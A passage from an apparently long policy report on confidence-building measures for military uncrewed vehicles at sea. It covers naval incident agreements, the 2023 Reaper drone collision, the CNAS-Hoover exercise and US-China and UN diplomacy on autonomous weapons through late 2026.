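| What would make it fire? | No | The answer lies in code or in an operator's orders |
| Who owns or controls it? | Often not | Several states buy the same model, and contractors operate some |
| Does it carry a nuclear weapon? | No | Nothing visible from a distance shows it |
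| How would its owner react to losing it? | No | Intentions are hidden and can change |

Shugart's proposals cover all uncrewed vehicles, not only autonomous ones, because no outsider can see whether a vehicle is autonomous or remotely piloted. How a vehicle is controlled may also change during an encounter, since many remotely piloted vehicles will probably switch to autonomous control if someone jams their radio link.

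In the feedback model of two reacting defences, stability depends on the product of both sides' multipliers, but outsiders can't verify the rival's multiplier. A navy could estimate part of it by recording hundreds of routine encounters and noting how the rival's vessels respond to a radar or a close approach. But routine encounters will not show when the vessels open fire. To find out, the navy would have to provoke them, and the rival might mistake the provocation for an attack. Shugart mentions that an adversary may force a reaction from an uncrewed vehicle to study its programming, which he calls "stimulative intelligence".

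### What earlier agreements achieved

The best-known precedent is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of one another, banned simulated attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and had the two navies meet every year to discuss incidents. Neither side had to reveal how its weapons worked, because a crew could see whether a launcher was pointing at it.

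The agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, according to CNAS, but it did not end them. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Similarly, agreements between China and India to limit forces along their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes there from 2020. Those agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

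In 2014, navies around the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It advises commanders to avoid actions that others could misinterpret, including aiming weapons or fire-control radars at the vessels they meet. The allied ship in the strait comes close to doing that when its system turns the launchers and switches on the guidance radar. The code relies on commanders to consider how such actions look, but the system reacts to a track without accounting for how the patrol vessel's crew will interpret its response.

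The United States and China signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014 and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. Chinese warships have still made close approaches that broke the international collision rules, as CNAS documents. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains that the memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The convention's definition of a warship requires a crew, so the memorandum appears to leave out uncrewed vessels.

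The assumption that ships have crews leaves other gaps. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it gives no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming its control link, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, also by Shugart. The memorandum's radio procedures are written for ships with someone aboard to answer, and the international collision rules require a lookout.

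On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed into international waters. Before the collision, Russian pilots had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. Shugart writes in War on the Rocks that these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But he thinks better rules would probably not have prevented the collision, because the pilots were interfering on purpose.

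Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera, which showed a fighter closing in and then a bent propeller. The United States did not retaliate with force. The case suggests that governments accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, and that this may tempt others to attack machines. China made much the same calculation in RAND's wargame when it sank an uncrewed cargo ship.

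### New rules for uncrewed vehicles

Shugart describes three ways to close these gaps. The United States, alone or with allies, could declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed vehicles. It could also negotiate small amendments with China or seek a broader agreement with new measures. The measures differ greatly in what the other side could check and how a dishonest state could exploit them.

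An uncrewed vessel could show a standard light or broadcast a code to indicate whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted. A patrol vessel's crew could use this to judge whether a radio warning was likely to reach a person. They could check that the signal was present, but not that it was true. A state could label a remotely piloted boat autonomous so that it could later blame software for a deliberate ramming, or label an autonomous boat remotely piloted to make it seem safer. Even a signal that was set honestly may be out of date if the boat has just lost its link to the operator.

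**Loss-of-control notices.** A state could announce that one of its vehicles no longer responds to commands. Sailors already use a comparable signal under the collision rules, which require a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly to show two red lights, one above the other. In the strait, the patrol vessel's crew might hold fire if they learned that an approaching drone boat was out of control. They could compare the notice with the boat's movements, but an operator can deliberately steer a boat erratically. A state could therefore send a boat into a rival's waters to gather intelligence and claim that it was out of control.

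The two sides could discourage false notices by making the sender give something up each time. For example, they could agree that anyone may tow or disable a vehicle after its owner has reported it out of control. However, the 2014 memorandum says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. Timing would also help to separate honest notices from excuses, since a warning sent before a collision is more credible than one sent afterwards.

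Each side could publish frequencies on which crewed ships can contact its uncrewed vehicles. This is among the easiest measures to check, because a crew can call and see whether anyone answers or the vehicle changes course. But an opponent would also learn which frequency to jam, and a third party could transmit false warnings on it. Digital signatures would help against such forgeries even between rivals, because each navy could give the other its vehicles' public keys.

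CNAS pairs this measure with a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors or disrupt its control links. A navy can usually tell that its drone has lost a signal, but it may not know whose transmitter caused the loss. In waters where satellite navigation already fails for many merchant ships, each side could accuse the other without being able to prove it.

Governments could declare unarmed zones, where uncrewed vehicles may operate only without weapons. Permanent zones are unlikely in disputed waters, but either side could announce a temporary one when tension rises. A rival can check whether a vehicle it has detected is in the zone and can see weapons on an open deck, but it cannot see a torpedo inside a hull or count submersibles it has not found. Some drones are also weapons themselves, so there may be no separate weapon to look for.

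The size of the zone determines which threats it protects against. Suppose two fleets keep armed drone boats at least 20 kilometres apart. A boat travelling at 15 metres a second needs 22 minutes to cross that distance, long enough for officers to telephone each other. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses it in 67 seconds, so the zone would offer little protection against missiles fired from its edge. A state could also announce a zone mainly to strengthen its claim to the water.

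Shugart proposes that neither side put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submersibles. An opponent could not verify this at sea. Inspectors with neutron detectors might check a vehicle in port, but its owner could load a weapon later. One expert told Shugart that the ban might also conflict with the US policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. The promise would still have some value, because each government could build its forces and train its crews on the assumption that the other's uncrewed vehicles carry no nuclear weapons. Relying on that assumption would be dangerous if the other government cheated.

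These rules could form part of a wider autonomous-incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement, with regular meetings and a procedure for exchanging information about accidents. By comparing their own recordings of the same encounter, both sides could check many claims without seeing any code. The records would need careful interpretation. If uncrewed vessels meet 1,000 times a year and break a rule by mistake in 1 per cent of encounters, they will produce about ten accidental violations. If the rival also orders two violations, only one in six is deliberate. Without meetings to discuss them, a navy might treat all twelve as hostile. But a state could also use the meetings to learn how the other side's machines fail.

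Experts who discussed a draft of Shugart's report also asked which unilateral declarations would be useful. Founders Pledge gives the example of a "shoot second" declaration, in which a state says its armed autonomous vehicles will fire only if fired upon. No outsider can verify this rule before a fight, and an opponent who believes the declaration might exploit it by shooting first. The rule also fails in the strait if the allied ship's software mistakes a false track for an incoming missile, because the ship could then fire first while still following the rule.

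### The CNAS-Hoover exercise

In 2023 CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution tested a draft of Shugart's proposals on a group of experts, including current and former US policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI companies. The participants discussed the draft, then took part in a scenario run by the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project and sent an observer, gives the fullest account of the set-up.

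The scenario was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed many uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles. The organisers divided the participants into groups, told each group that different confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis, and asked it to work out what would happen. Comparing the groups could show whether the measures made any difference, which a single game could not.

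Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt such measures even if China refused, or agreed and then broke its word. But Shugart writes in War on the Rocks that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, and that leaders might then want to use uncrewed vehicles because losing one would kill no one.

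Both findings can be true if the measures mainly prevent crises from starting. But both findings are the judgements of experts at one workshop about a hypothetical future. The exercise is better evidence of weaknesses in the proposals than of how much the proposals would reduce the risk of war.

### Whether the measures would survive a crisis

Shugart's broader package would let either side exempt its uncrewed vehicles from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it wanted. This makes the agreement easier to sign, because navies don't have to fear that the rules will restrict them in a war. But it also lets a government drop the rules just when an accident has become most dangerous. A public suspension would at least warn the other side that the old signals no longer applied, though it might be taken as preparation for an attack.

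Leaders might also have a defensible reason to suspend the rules. Shugart describes uncrewed vehicles as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to show resolve by risking or destroying machines instead of people. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing people would have been disproportionate. A rule that protected drones as fully as crewed aircraft might remove this option. In RAND's game, however, the side that had lost its machines eventually sank a crewed submarine, so relying on this option may be risky.

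China's attitude to verification is another obstacle. Chinese officials tend to think that inspections help the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe the United States misused them to gain an opening into Soviet society, according to research that CNAS cites. Western governments often treat verification as a way to build trust, while China tends to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. The most promising measures are therefore probably those that each side can check with its own radars and cameras, without admitting inspectors.

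A false signal can do more harm than no signal, because it may lead the other crew to relax. Navies can limit the damage by treating a signal as one report among several. If a drone boat announces that it is unarmed and remotely piloted but keeps accelerating towards a ship, the crew should give more weight to its movement than to its broadcast. A violation can also become an excuse for retaliation, which is a reason to keep the rules few and clear enough for machines to follow reliably.

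Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by acting alone, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave safely anyway. He told Breaking Defense that a public declaration would also put pressure on Beijing, though he acknowledges elsewhere that it might have the opposite effect if China sees it as an American attempt to write the rules first.

In the feedback model, if both sides have multipliers of 1.1, one navy can stop the escalation alone by lowering its own multiplier to below about 0.91, provided the rival doesn't respond to restraint by becoming bolder. The team playing China did become bolder when it faced a cautious AI council in the simulated Taiwan crisis. A navy could reduce that danger by making its machines slower to react while stating clearly what its commanders will defend.

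### Diplomacy up to late 2026

Governments have made more progress on statements and communication channels than on rules for particular machines. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an important political commitment, but neither government can verify that the other is keeping it, and it does not cover the warning software that shapes what a leader believes before deciding. It also would not stop either state from putting a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed submersible, provided a person gave the order to use it.

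In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House's uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one has "AI". Both governments promised a further exchange on risks and benefits in or by November. The agreed wording does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a military drone that had lost contact with its operator.

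A second commitment from the summit may matter more at sea. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the ministry gave few details. Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His position rules out any early exchange of code but leaves room for measures that rely on observation.

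The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have concentrated on whether to ban or restrict autonomous weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A United Nations transcript records Turkey's understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

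A definition of this kind is difficult to enforce from outside. The draft definition in *Rolling text* (2025), by the expert group that conducts the talks (the GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Whether anyone intervenes is one of the facts that Shugart considers unverifiable. The patrol vessel might meet the definition under one software setting but not another, and the captain could not tell by looking at the ship which setting was on. A treaty could still influence what companies build, what states export and how they train their forces.

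States then disagreed about what to do with the text. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States and Russia were expected to oppose talks on binding rules at the convention's review conference the following month, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

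Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result. Brazil had joined six other countries in proposing negotiations, and its ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

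The US-China channel could be useful sooner than a treaty, although it is too slow to help the captain within forty seconds. If the allied ship fires at a phantom missile and the interceptor comes down near the patrol vessel, officials could use the channel to explain the error before the rival's fleet responds, but only if the rival answers. According to CNAS, China has often rebuffed American attempts to restore military communications and seems to regard such communications as a reward for better relations. The channel may therefore be least available after a serious incident.
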